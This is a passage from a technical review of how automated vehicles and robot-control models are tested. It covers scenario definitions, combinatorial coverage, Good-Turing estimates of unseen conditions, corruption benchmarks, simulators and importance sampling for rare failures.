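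Regulators use similar comparisons. According to Zhu, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the European Union's approval rules refer to data on carefully driven vehicles.

A simple calculation shows how the comparison works. Suppose a careful driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the stopping distance is

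*d* = 1.2*v* + *v*²/(2 × 7.5).

A car needs about 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 15 metres from 30 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead, only the slower driver will stop in time. Whether the collision counts as preventable therefore depends on how fast a careful driver would pass a row of parked vans. A developer who models only the driver's reactions and takes the speed limit as the approach speed will class too many collisions as unpreventable, because a careful driver would have avoided some of them by slowing down beforehand.

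Comparing an AI system with a careful human driver means counting weaknesses that only machines have as failures. Such a driver would normally stop for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, so a car that doesn't brake for one has failed.

ISO 34502 suits a developer who already has a list of scenarios and needs to decide which ones the car must handle. ISO wrote it for motorways and similar roads, where most disturbances are movements of other vehicles that engineers can describe with a few distances and speeds. It helps less with the officer, whose signals matter more than their position. For a city junction, STPA is probably the better place to start. CV-HAZOP is most useful for judging a camera's test data. It needs little prior knowledge of the system, so a team can use it before the design is settled.

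### Mining records of disengagements

A disengagement is a moment in a test drive when the automated system stops driving and a human takes over. Zhu prefers disengagement records to crash reports, most of which involve human drivers. Crash reports show what people find difficult and can omit scenes that are easy for a person but hard for a machine.

Zhu used records of Volkswagen's test drives in cities and built software that automatically reconstructs the scene around each disengagement, so that engineers can replay it in simulation. The software works from the list of objects the car perceived, which may contain the error that caused the disengagement, such as a phantom vehicle. It therefore corrects inaccurate objects, selects the relevant road users, and looks for phantoms and missed objects.

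The reconstruction cannot restore a pedestrian the car never detected, because the list of detected objects has no record of them. The reconstructed road would be empty, and the human's intervention would look unnecessary. An engineer would have to watch the video to find out what happened.

Disengagements also depend on the human driver's judgement, and some drivers take over early to be safe. Zhu notes that Waymo used simulation to estimate what its cars would have done if the driver had not intervened, which helps to separate cautious interventions from necessary ones. But if drivers take over whenever they see a police officer, the company will collect many recordings of officers but very few of its cars' mistakes in responding to them. Once the cars run without anyone in the driver's seat, developers no longer have these disengagements to study and have to use other signs of trouble,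 such as hard braking and requests for remote help.

### Whether analysis foresees real failures

In all these analyses, experts can list only the conditions they can imagine. Zhu accepts that analysis suffers from human bias and can produce unrealistic conditions. Analysts may also overlook the same conditions as the designers, as testers often do. Poddey and colleagues warn that developers may then discover a failure only through a serious accident, which their existing models cannot explain.

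Guide words reduce this problem a little, because they make experts consider combinations they would otherwise skip. They can also help experts describe a danger without foreseeing its cause. In 2010, applying "faster" to a pedestrian would have suggested an upright person moving at 20 km/h, which is enough for a useful test, even if nobody had predicted electric scooters. But this works only if somebody has already listed the pedestrian's speed as a variable.

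Language models might help analysts work through the many combinations. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether these models can support the early stages of an analysis, using a portable water-production system as its case. Using a model would avoid the boredom people feel after reviewing 800 combinations, but people would still have to check its suggestions, and it may have learned the same blind spots from human writing.

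Analysis and field data reveal different dangerous conditions. Through analysis, a team can anticipate a bus hiding an officer from one of its cars before this has ever happened. The team would probably not think of a rolling roadblock if none of its members had driven in California, but one recording would be enough to add it to the tests. Field data can reveal conditions that nobody imagined, but only if they have already occurred and been recorded.

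It is unclear how much analysis contributes. No published study seems to have counted how many of a system's failures after release were on a list written beforehand. The experiment by Zendel and colleagues shows that the hazards on their list are difficult for software, but not that the list includes most of the hazards that are difficult for it.

Such a study would also have to decide what counts as foreseeing a failure. One CV-HAZOP entry from 2015 describes an object with both shiny and dull surfaces, whose glare disturbs recognition. A generous judge would count this as predicting the failures with reflective strips in the IIHS tests ten years later, but the entry mentions neither clothing nor darkness, and nobody knows whether glare caused the cars to fail. A carmaker who read the entry in 2015 would also have had 946 others to consider.

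Poddey and colleagues want developers to write down the assumptions behind their analysis and keep checking them while the system is in use, with methods that do not rely on the same assumptions. For example, a team might assume that an officer who disappears from the camera's view has stopped directing traffic. The cars could record how often an officer reappears in the same place within a few seconds. If this happened regularly, the team would know the assumption was wrong, possibly before anyone was hurt.

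## Choosing test cases and measuring coverage

Even a short list of conditions produces more combinations than a team can test, so the team has to choose which ones to test. It then measures coverage, which is the share of a defined set of conditions or combinations that the tests have exercised. Even 100% coverage means little unless the team also states what that set contains.

### From a sentence to a test case

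"A pedestrian crosses at night in the rain" describes many different events, so it isn't specific enough to run as a test. The German PEGASUS project, in which carmakers, suppliers, certification bodies and research institutes developed test methods for automated driving, used three levels of scenario to turn such a description into a test. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines all three. A functional scenario describes the setting and events in words. A logical scenario expresses these as quantities, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each quantity.

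The table takes one invented pedestrian crossing through all three levels.

| | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Approaches a crossing | 20–50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Pedestrian | Walks out from behind a parked van | 0.8–2.0 metres per second | 1.4 metres per second |
| Distance to the car at that moment | Fairly short | 10–60 metres | 25 metres |
| Street lighting | Dim | 5–20 lux | 10 lux |
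| Rain | Light | 0.5–2.5 mm an hour | 2 mm an hour |

A logical scenario must also preserve the relations between things. In an example from Menzel and colleagues, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car. For the crossing, "from behind a parked van" becomes the condition that the van blocks the line from the car's camera to the pedestrian until the pedestrian steps out. Engineers can also specify how likely each value is, for example that most people walk at about 1.4 metres per second, and how one value limits another, for example that the car must drive more slowly in rain.

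The team also has to define what the car should do in a concrete scenario. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a test case as a scenario with pass and fail criteria added. Here the criterion could be that the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian. A car needs about 21 metres to stop from 40 km/h on a wet road, so 25 metres is enough. If the distance were 15 metres, the car couldn't stop in time from that speed, and the team would have to decide whether it should have slowed down before reaching the van.

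Engineers don't always mean the same thing by a "concrete" scenario. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates scenarios that fix the values of attributes from those that fix every road user's trajectory. At the crossing, if the team fixes only the pedestrian's initial speed, the simulated pedestrian can still hesitate when the car brakes late, but if it fixes the whole trajectory, the pedestrian will keep walking whatever the car does.

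A continuous range contains infinitely many values, so one logical scenario yields infinitely many concrete ones. Even in steps of 1 km/h, 0.1 metres per second, 1 metre, 1 lux and 0.1 millimetres an hour, this crossing has about 6.9 million versions. Testers usually reduce the number by grouping values they expect to have the same effect, testing at the edges of each group, and combining the resulting values systematically. Menzel and colleagues consider this a sound way to generate tests, but point out that it includes no way to determine meaningful coverage.

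### Covering every pair and every triple

Suppose the team takes ten attributes from its ODD and divides each into four values, such as no, light, moderate and heavy rain. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one simulated test a minute, running them all would take about two years.

Combinatorial testing avoids most of this work by assuming that a failure usually depends on only a few conditions at once. Headlamps reflected in a wet road at night can hide the painted lines whatever the values of the other eight attributes. The team therefore requires every pair of values, or every triple, to appear in at least one test:

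Pairs: 45 ways to choose two attributes × 4² = 720

Triples: 120 ways to choose three attributes × 4³ = 7,680

Each test contains one value for each of the ten attributes, so it covers 45 pairs of values. But it can include only one of the 16 combinations of, say, rain and lighting, so covering all pairs takes at least 16 tests. By the same reasoning, covering all triples takes at least 64.

Mathematicians call a set of tests that meets such a requirement a covering array. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists proven results on the smallest possible sizes. For ten attributes with four values each, covering every combination of values for any two attributes takes more than 16 tests, and for any three attributes more than 64.

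| Requirement | Combinations to cover | Simple minimum | Proved minimum | Smallest known set in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 720 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| All triples | 7,680 | 64 | 76 | 112 |

Sixteen tests are enough for up to five four-valued attributes, but a sixth raises the minimum to at least 19. The exact minimum for ten was unknown in 2010, because nobody had found a set of 23 or proved that none existed. Somebody may have improved on these sizes since, but a tester has little reason to care whether the best set has 24 tests or 22. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) reports that Colbourn's standard tables of the smallest known sets were discontinued in 2025 after Colbourn retired, though copies survive.

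For attributes with only two values, mathematicians do know the exact minimum for pairs. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives it as the smallest *N* for which the number of attributes is no more than

C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Six tests cover all pairs of ten attributes, since C(5, 3) = 10, and ten tests can cover all pairs of 126. This slow growth is useful in an open environment, where teams keep discovering attributes that they had left out. Adding one to the list costs few extra tests, or none.

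The reported coverage depends heavily on whether the requirement is to cover pairs, triples or full combinations. Each test contains 120 triples, so the 24 tests that cover every pair can cover at most 2,880 of the 7,680 triples, or 37.5%. The 112 tests that cover every triple exercise about 0.01% of the full combinations.

Excluding combinations that can't occur can increase the number of tests needed to cover every pair of values. Suppose there are three attributes with two values each: the road has one lane or two in the car's direction, the car is in the first or second lane, and it is day or night. If every combination were possible, four tests would cover all the pairs. But a car can't be in the second lane of a one-lane road, so the team needs five tests: the one-lane road by day and by night, the second lane of a two-lane road by day and by night, and the first lane of a two-lane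 road at either time. The 2026 paper studies how to find the smallest sets of tests under such restrictions.

### Projection coverage

A covering array helps a team that is designing tests from scratch. A team that already has thousands of street pictures wants to know which combinations they lack. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed a measure for this purpose. The team chooses a small number *k*, and looks at every choice of *k* attributes in turn, ignoring the rest. For each combination of their values, it counts the pictures up to a required number. The coverage is

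Σ min(pictures available, pictures required) / Σ pictures required,

where the sums run over all the combinations that can occur. The cap prevents a thousand extra pictures of sunny streets from making up for a missing picture of fog.

Cheng and colleagues multiply weights to set how many data points each combination of conditions needs. If a team gives rain a weight of 3 and night a weight of 2, it needs at least six pictures of rainy nights. One of their examples has three attributes with three values each, and every value has a weight of 2. The data consist of six points. Three are identical, two others match each other, and the last is different from the rest, with no values shared between these groups. When attributes are counted separately, the data supply 15 of the 18 required points, or 83% coverage. When attributes are counted in pairs, each combination needs four points, and the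 data supply 18 of the 108 required, or 17%. Reporting only the 83% would hide how few combinations the data contain.

With *k* fixed at two or three, the amount of data needed stays manageable as the list grows. Twenty attributes with three values each have 3,486,784,401 combinations but only 1,710 pairs. (For triples, Cheng and colleagues print 10,260, but the correct number is 30,780.)

They also built a prototype that fills gaps in coverage. It repeatedly finds the combination that would add the most coverage and creates that scene in the driving simulator CARLA. They tried it with six attributes: the weather, whether the road curves, the number of lanes, the car's lane, whether there are vehicles ahead, and whether there are oncoming vehicles. These attributes have 72 possible combinations and 69 pairs of values. The prototype started from five randomly chosen pictures and generated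 six more, and the 11 pictures together covered every pair.

This shows that software can find and fill the gaps in a dataset, but not that filling them improves testing. Cheng and colleagues didn't run a detector on the 11 pictures and compare its failures with those on 11 random pictures.

Testers can measure coverage by hazards instead of attributes. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest using the share of CV-HAZOP hazards that appear in a test set, which Zendel and colleagues counted for KITTI. Padusinski and colleagues would add the relations between objects, using a graph that links each object to its parts and surroundings and records where recognition fails. A tester could then see that a model misses people in front of parkland, or when only an arm is visible. An ordinary list would count "pedestrian present" and "park present" as a covered pair even if the park were across the road from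 the pedestrian.

### What full pair coverage leaves out

A test set with full pair coverage can miss a failure within one of its values. Suppose "medium distance" means that the pedestrian appears 20 to 40 metres away. The team tests it at 35 metres, the car stops, and the team marks the value as covered. If the car reacts too slowly to stop within 25 metres, the test won't show it. Testing at both ends of the range would catch this fault, because a car that can't stop within 25 metres can't stop within 20 either. But performance doesn't always improve or worsen steadily across a range. The Honda in the IIHS tests did best for white clothing at the middle of three light levels, so tests at two values may not reveal a failure or a success between them.

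Testing each pair once also gives weak evidence. If a detector misses one pedestrian in ten on wet roads at night, a single picture of those conditions has only a 10% chance of showing a miss. The team needs 22 independent pictures for a 90% chance of seeing at least one. With ten four-valued attributes, testing every pair 22 times takes at least 16 × 22 = 352 pictures, compared with at least 16 for testing every pair once.

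A list of attributes can also miss the order of events. Suppose a traffic officer signals a car to stop, a bus hides the officer, and the officer then leaves. A list with the attributes "signal", "hidden" and "officer leaves" counts this combination as covered whichever event comes first. But the car has to remember the signal if the bus arrives afterwards, and never detects it if the bus arrives first. Three events can occur in six orders and five events in 120, so adding order to the list multiplies the number of tests. Cheng and colleagues left sequences of images for later work.

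Coverage also doesn't measure attributes that the ODD leaves out. A team that doesn't list clothing can reach 100% coverage without testing reflective strips, so anyone who compares two products by their coverage should first compare their lists of attributes.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Although a team can't list the conditions it has missed, it can estimate how often they will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If *N* is the number of observations and *n*₁ is the number of types seen once, the chance that the next observation belongs to a new type is about

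*n*₁/*N*.

Suppose a team records 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders, and sorts them by what the person is doing and carrying. Forty types occur only once, such as somebody on stilts or a rider leading a second horse. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of an unrecorded type is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so the team should expect about four such encounters in the next 1,000.

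Suppose the team sets aside one of its 10,000 encounters and checks whether the same type appears among the other 9,999. If the type is one of the 40 seen only once, it won't appear, and the encounter would have been new to the team. Repeating this for every encounter gives 40 new ones out of 10,000. The next encounter should therefore have about a 0.4% chance of being new, if it comes from the same source as the others.

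The estimate gives the combined frequency of the unseen types but not their number. There might be 40 types, each with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in a given encounter, or 4,000 types, each with a one in a million chance. Both add up to 0.4%. After another 50,000 encounters, the team would have met nearly all of the 40, but only about 200 of the 4,000. The estimate also doesn't show whether a new type is dangerous. A person on stilts may be easy for the car to detect and avoid.

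The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its encounters. If it records the exact colour of every coat, nearly every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. With only "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "other", the estimate will be close to zero, and people on electric scooters will be counted in one of those three categories. A useful rule is to separate two types only if the car might need to detect or respond to them differently, although the team has to guess which differences matter in this way.

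The estimate also depends on what the team counts as one observation. A camera that films somebody on stilts for ten seconds at 30 pictures a second produces 300 pictures. If the team counts each picture, the type has occurred 300 times and doesn't contribute to *n*₁, even though the car has met only one such person. The estimate will then be far too low.

Most importantly, the method assumes that future encounters will come from the same mix as past ones. An open environment breaks this assumption. If the team made its recordings between May and September, 0.4% is a reasonable estimate for another week in September. But on the first snowy morning in January, people pull sledges, walk in the road because the pavement is icy, and cover their faces with scarves, so far more than 0.4% of encounters may be new. Expanding to another city can have the same effect, as can a new kind of vehicle or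 pedestrians growing bolder around driverless cars.

To check how badly the assumption fails, the team can calculate the estimate from recordings made through June, then find what share of July's encounters belong to types it hadn't seen before. If the estimate was 0.4% and the actual share is 2%, the mix is changing or the team has counted its observations wrongly. A close match is some evidence against gradual change, but it doesn't rule out a sudden one.

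### Sampling by frequency or by severity

A team must also decide how many tests to run in common conditions and how many in dangerous ones. If it samples by frequency, it tests each condition about as often as the car will meet it in use. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend this for test data, and the PEGASUS method allows it because engineers can draw concrete values from the probability distributions in a logical scenario. If the team samples by severity, it runs more tests where a failure would do more harm.

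The following table compares two ways to divide 1,000 tests, using invented failure rates.

| Encounter | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Tests by frequency | Tests by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult at a crossing in daylight | 90% | 0% | 900 | 300 |
| Adult at a crossing on a rainy night | 9.9% | 2% | 99 | 300 |
| Child running out from behind a van | 0.1% | 50% | 1 | 400 |

If the team draws 1,000 tests at random, according to how often each situation occurs, it will see two or three failures on average, which matches the true failure rate of about 0.25%. But these tests reveal almost nothing about how the car handles a child running out. There is a 37% chance that none of them includes this situation, and if one does, the car has an even chance of passing.

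Sampling by severity leads to about 206 failures, 200 of them with the child, so the team can hardly overlook the problem. However, 20.6% is more than 80 times the failure rate in use. To correct for this, the team can weight the failure rates by the real shares, as with the detection rates for rainy nights:

0.90 × 0% + 0.099 × 2% + 0.001 × 50% ≈ 0.25%

This correction is only as accurate as the estimated share of each type of encounter, and the shares of rare types are the hardest to measure. If children actually account for 0.5% of encounters and rainy nights for 9.5%, the failure rate is 0.44%.

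Under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics, carmakers already rate hazards by how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt, and whether somebody could still prevent the harm, as Menzel and colleagues explain. A low frequency can be misleading for a fleet. A single car might take months to meet a child running out from behind a van, but at the rate in the table, a fleet with 100,000 pedestrian encounters a day would meet one about 100 times a day.

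A mistake's severity also depends on the conditions, so Kuwajima and colleagues set different required rates for day and night. They note that CV-HAZOP proposed giving each hazard in its catalogue a criticality, so that testers could measure how much of the total criticality their data cover. Missing one deadly hazard would then lower the score more than missing several harmless ones.

Sampling by severity has the same main weakness as hazard analysis, because experts can't rate conditions they never thought of, such as reflective strips. A random sample of real driving can include such conditions, but it will include the rare ones only by luck.

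A team therefore needs both kinds of test set and should keep them separate. It can use the severity set to look for faults and the frequency set to estimate how often the car will fail in use. The Good-Turing estimate works only with the frequency set. If engineers deliberately add 500 recordings of unusual vehicles, the number of types seen once may rise sharply even though the traffic on the street is the same.

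## Testing with altered data, simulation and test tracks

To find out whether a car detects a pedestrian in fog, engineers can add artificial fog to an existing photograph, simulate a foggy street, or put a dummy on a test track and fill the air with water droplets. Altering the photograph costs almost nothing, but the scene can't respond to what the car does. In a simulation the car can brake and the pedestrian can hesitate, but the result depends on how accurate the models of both are. A track test uses real light, water and brakes, but every run takes staff, equipment and time.

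### Adding fog, snow and blur to recorded data

A corruption benchmark is a set of ordinary pictures to which software has added defects such as fog, snow, noise or blur, usually at several levels of severity. The best-known early example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019 for models that name the object in a photograph. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies the idea to driving video, combining ten clips with 12 kinds of camera defect at five levels of severity to make 600 altered clips. Each altered clip is aligned with its original pixel for pixel, so if a detector finds a cyclist in the original and misses the same cyclist in the altered one, the added defect must be the reason.

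The simplest way to add fog to a photograph is to mix every pixel with pale grey, using more grey for each level of severity. But real fog hides distant things more than near ones. To imitate this, the software needs the distance to everything in the picture, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, used such defects to test vision-language-action models, which build on software trained on pictures and text and turn what a camera records into a planned path. Each model planned the next four seconds of driving in 12,146 recorded scenes. A program scored each plan from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, among other things. These are the average scores of five of the models:

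| Model | Clear pictures | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.9 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| OneVL | 88.9 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 79.8 | 59.2 | 56.9 |

The five models score within two points of each other on clear pictures, but almost 32 points separate the best from the worst in artificial snow. Fu and colleagues ranked 11 models on both sets of pictures, and 17 of the 55 possible pairs changed order. A buyer who compared only the clear scores could easily choose the wrong model for a snowy city. AutoVLA reads 12 pictures for each plan and some of the others read only one, so the larger number of spoiled pictures may have contributed to the drop in its score in snow.

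These tests are quick. ReCogDrive-8B takes about 0.6 seconds per scene on one processor, so it can finish all 12,146 scenes in about two hours. Repeating them with nine kinds of defect takes less than a day. But the other vehicles in the recordings don't react to the plan, and the scoring can exaggerate small differences between plans. In one scene, the best and worst of six plans by the same model were less than half a metre apart. Two scored about 87, and the other four scored zero because they barely left the road.

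Developers can also train a model on the same defects that the benchmark contains. When Fu and colleagues added blurred and darkened pictures to the training data, the average loss from those two defects fell from 2.2 points to 0.4, and the score on clear pictures stayed the same. The training helped with motion blur too, but hardly at all with noise or heavy image compression. A high score may therefore show only that the developers trained on the tester's filters. Testers can guard against this by keeping some kinds of defect secret, just as they can with a test mannequin's outfits.

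### When a steady score is a bad sign

A model that doesn't use its camera images will score the same in fog as in sunshine. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found this problem using a benchmark called DriveBench. They tested 12 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on street scenes with 15 kinds of defect. The questions included whether a particular vehicle was turning or going straight. The researchers also replaced the pictures with black ones.

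OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 59.0% of the multiple-choice questions about perception correctly with clear pictures and 59.5% with black ones. People scored 93.3% with the clear pictures. The model could do better than chance without a picture because the question mentioned which camera had recorded the vehicle and where it appeared, which is often enough to make a good guess. Other models did use the pictures. For example, the larger version of Qwen2-VL dropped from 60.0% to 23.5% without them.

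In 2026, Fu and colleagues tested newer models by replacing their camera images with plain grey pictures. The scores of AutoVLA and one of the researchers' own models fell by 43 to 50 points, so both clearly relied on their cameras. The score of an early version of another model, NoRD, fell by only 18.6 points. Testers should try a blank picture before they interpret any score for bad weather, since this takes no more work than applying another filter.

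Xie and colleagues also mentioned the defect in the question, for example by adding that it was a snowy day. Most models' accuracy then fell, partly because some answered that the picture was too poor to judge. That may be the best answer for a car that can slow down or ask for help, but a multiple-choice test marks it wrong.

### Whether artificial weather predicts real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial and real weather using models that label every pixel of a street picture as road, person, car and so on. They tested each model on clear pictures with added defects and on real pictures of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. They set the defects to the middle of five severity levels because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong.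 They then calculated the correlation between the models' scores on the artificial pictures and their scores on the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

| Artificial defect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 defects | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial defects are a reliable substitute when researchers compare models on average. This seems fair for choosing between models, but a team testing how its car handles fog would learn little from the fog filter. It would learn more about this from the frost filter, even though that filter lays a picture of ice crystals over the scene. The brightness filter changes the whole picture but leaves out the headlamps, street lamps and reflections that make night scenes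 difficult.

Even a high correlation shows only that the same models do well on pictures with real snow and pictures with artificial snow. If real snow lowered every model's score by 20 points more than artificial snow did, the correlation could still be perfect. A team therefore can't use the score on artificial snow to estimate how many pedestrians its car will miss.

Researchers can make the severity levels more realistic by measuring real weather first. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, does this for rain and snow. It accepts an artificial level only if selected visual features of the picture fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles for real rainy or snowy pictures. This excludes unrealistically thick snow, but it doesn't show that models make the same mistakes on artificial pictures as on real ones. Other researchers use real recordings. *Towards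 Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists one new benchmark of winter driving and another with camera, lidar and radar data from real fog, rain, snow and low light.

### Robot arms that act on altered data

A recorded driving scene stays the same whatever path the model plans, but a small error in a robot arm's movement changes what its camera records next. Researchers often study this in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as picking up a tin of soup. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven things about these tasks and tested ten models that control the arm. The table shows how often three of the models completed a task.

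| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

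UniVLA almost never succeeded after a change in camera position, which could happen in a home if somebody bumped it. Lighting mattered less for models with a second camera on the arm's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three of these models still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks, because the wrist camera gave them a close view of the object.

Rewording the instruction also did less harm than one might expect, partly because some models hardly used it. OpenVLA-OFT completed one group of tasks about as often without an instruction as with one. When the researchers changed the object named in the instruction from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm often still reached for the soup.

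Later models do better. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% after a change in camera position, 66.0% after a change in starting position and 98.3% after a change in lighting. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, still found large losses with a wider set of disturbances. They tested seven models with 22 disturbances at three severities, on 40 tasks with five random starts each:

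40 × 22 × 3 × 5 = 13,200 disturbed runs per model.

The models completed 79% to 97% of undisturbed tasks but only 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. Testing with only mild motion blur would have missed a large difference between two of the models, π0.5 and TBD-VLA. In mild blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate and TBD-VLA kept about 68%. In strong blur, TBD-VLA still kept about 68%, but π0.5 kept 0.5%.

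Chen and colleagues also disturbed the commands sent to the arm. For every model, delaying commands did more harm than dropping some of them. Altered photographs could not have revealed this, because the problem appears only when the machine acts.

Competing text in the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.4% of its normal success rate, even though Fei and colleagues had found it could do some tasks without any instruction. Extra words can evidently disrupt a model even when it doesn't use the instruction's meaning.

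### Simulating what the sensors register

Driving simulators differ in how much of the car they test. The simplest ones skip the sensors and give the planning software a correct list of nearby objects. Fraunhofer's *Intelligent Testing beyond Scenario Replay* describes this as a way to test prediction and planning in isolation. This method could test how a car responds to a flooded lane, but not whether the car detects the flooding.

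To test detection, the simulator has to reproduce what the sensors would register. The Driving Intelligence Validation Platform (DIVP), which 13 universities and companies developed, does this by simulating the physics. According to SIP-adus, the Japanese government programme behind it, DIVP follows light from its source to the camera's output. It calculates the sun's position from the time and place, and uses measured properties of materials to calculate how surfaces reflect the light. It then calculates how rain or fog weakens and scatters the light, and how the windscreen, lens and image sensor change it. Separate models do the same for radar waves and lidar pulses. The lidar model includes false points from raindrops and mirror images from wet roads.

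The developers compared each part of the simulator with measurements from real sensors. The two matched well at night, when the sun was behind an object, and when there were raindrops on the glass. Falling snow was harder to simulate, and the developers were still checking their snow model when the programme published its final report in 2023. So the simulator was already useful for studying low sun, but teams could not yet rely on it for snowstorms.

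To build a learned world model, developers train a neural network on many recordings until it can generate what the sensors would plausibly register next, given what the car does. An engineer can start with a dry street and ask for snow, and if the car turns left, the generated view turns with it. Waymo announced such a model in February 2026. It builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera and lidar data together.

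World models offer far more variety than engineers could build by hand, but their errors are harder to find. If DIVP makes wet asphalt too shiny, an engineer can measure real asphalt and correct the simulated reflectivity. A world model has no such setting because it has learned what scenes usually look like, so it is probably least reliable for the rare details that testers most need. It might generate convincing reflective strips on a black jacket without reproducing whatever made the Honda fail to brake in the IIHS tests. It might also generate a flooded road with no definite depth, so testers could not decide whether the car should have stopped.

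Simulators also make it easy to change one thing at a time. *Fail2Drive* (2026) adds unfamiliar objects, layouts and behaviour to the CARLA simulator. It pairs each changed route with an ordinary one at the same location, so testers can measure the effect of the change. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), a system that coordinates a driving model's tasks, scored about 97.7 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a popular set of CARLA routes. With the same driving model, it scored 87.4 on Fail2Drive, averaged over ordinary and changed routes, compared with 74.8 for the driving model alone.

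### Simulating people who react

Simulated people are useful because recorded pedestrians reacted only to what the old software did. The simplest ones follow a rule, such as waiting at the kerb until the car is more than 40 metres away or slower than 15 km/h. Developers can also train a model on recordings of real pedestrians, so that some simulated people are bold and others timid.

In a simulation, the variety in people's behaviour matters more than the average. Suppose one pedestrian in 100 takes a slowing car as an invitation to cross, but the car has slowed only for a bend and is about to speed up. If every simulated pedestrian behaves like the average one, the simulation will never produce the resulting collision. To check the variety, a team can compare simulated people with recordings of real people that it did not use to build the simulation. It might compare how large a gap between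 cars people accept, and how often they start to cross and then turn back.

Testers can also deliberately make simulated people behave in ways that are hard for the system to handle. Fraunhofer asks how to do this while keeping them realistic. If a pedestrian always jumps out when the car can no longer stop, every car will hit them and testers can't tell a good car from a bad one. ISO 34502 helps by comparing the car with a careful driver, which excludes collisions that such a driver could not have prevented either.

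Some behaviour is hard to simulate because there are few recordings of it. A team that has only 50 recordings of traffic officers will have to write most of the officer's behaviour by hand, so the test will show whether the car responds correctly to the team's idea of an officer. Recordings can also become outdated. If pedestrians become bolder after a fleet arrives, simulated pedestrians based on earlier recordings will be too timid, and the car will seem safer in simulation than it is on the road.

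### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Suppose a car fails once in a million encounters. If a team simulates *n* encounters at random and the probability of failure is *p*, the relative error of its estimate is about

1/√(*np*).

For a relative error of 10%, *np* has to be 100, so the team needs about 100 failures. If *p* is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. At a minute each, the runs would take one computer about 190 years.

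Like sampling by severity, importance sampling overrepresents dangerous encounters and then corrects for this, which reduces the number of runs. Suppose the car fails only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van against a low sun. This happens in one encounter in 10,000, and the car then fails once in 100 times, which gives one failure in a million encounters overall. If the team simulates only these encounters, 10,000 runs will produce about 100 failures. Each one counts as only 1/10,000 of a failure, because the team has made the encounter 10,000 times as common:

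100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 runs = 1/1,000,000.

The answer is the same, with the same relative error of about 10%, after a week of computing.

In general, if *P*(*x*) is the real probability of an encounter *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulation, a failure in that encounter counts as *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) failures. This gives the right answer on average as long as the simulation includes every kind of encounter in which the car might fail. If the car also fails once in a million ordinary encounters, the true rate is about two in a million, but a team that simulates only vans and low sun will still estimate one in a million, with a misleadingly small estimated error.

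Including a few ordinary encounters only partly solves the problem. If they make up 1% of the 10,000 runs, the team will probably see no failure among those 100 runs. But a single failure among them would count as about 100, and the estimate would jump from one in a million to one in 100. The method therefore works well only when the testers already have a good idea of where the failures are. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) says the main challenge is choosing what to simulate more often, especially when there are many conditions to vary.

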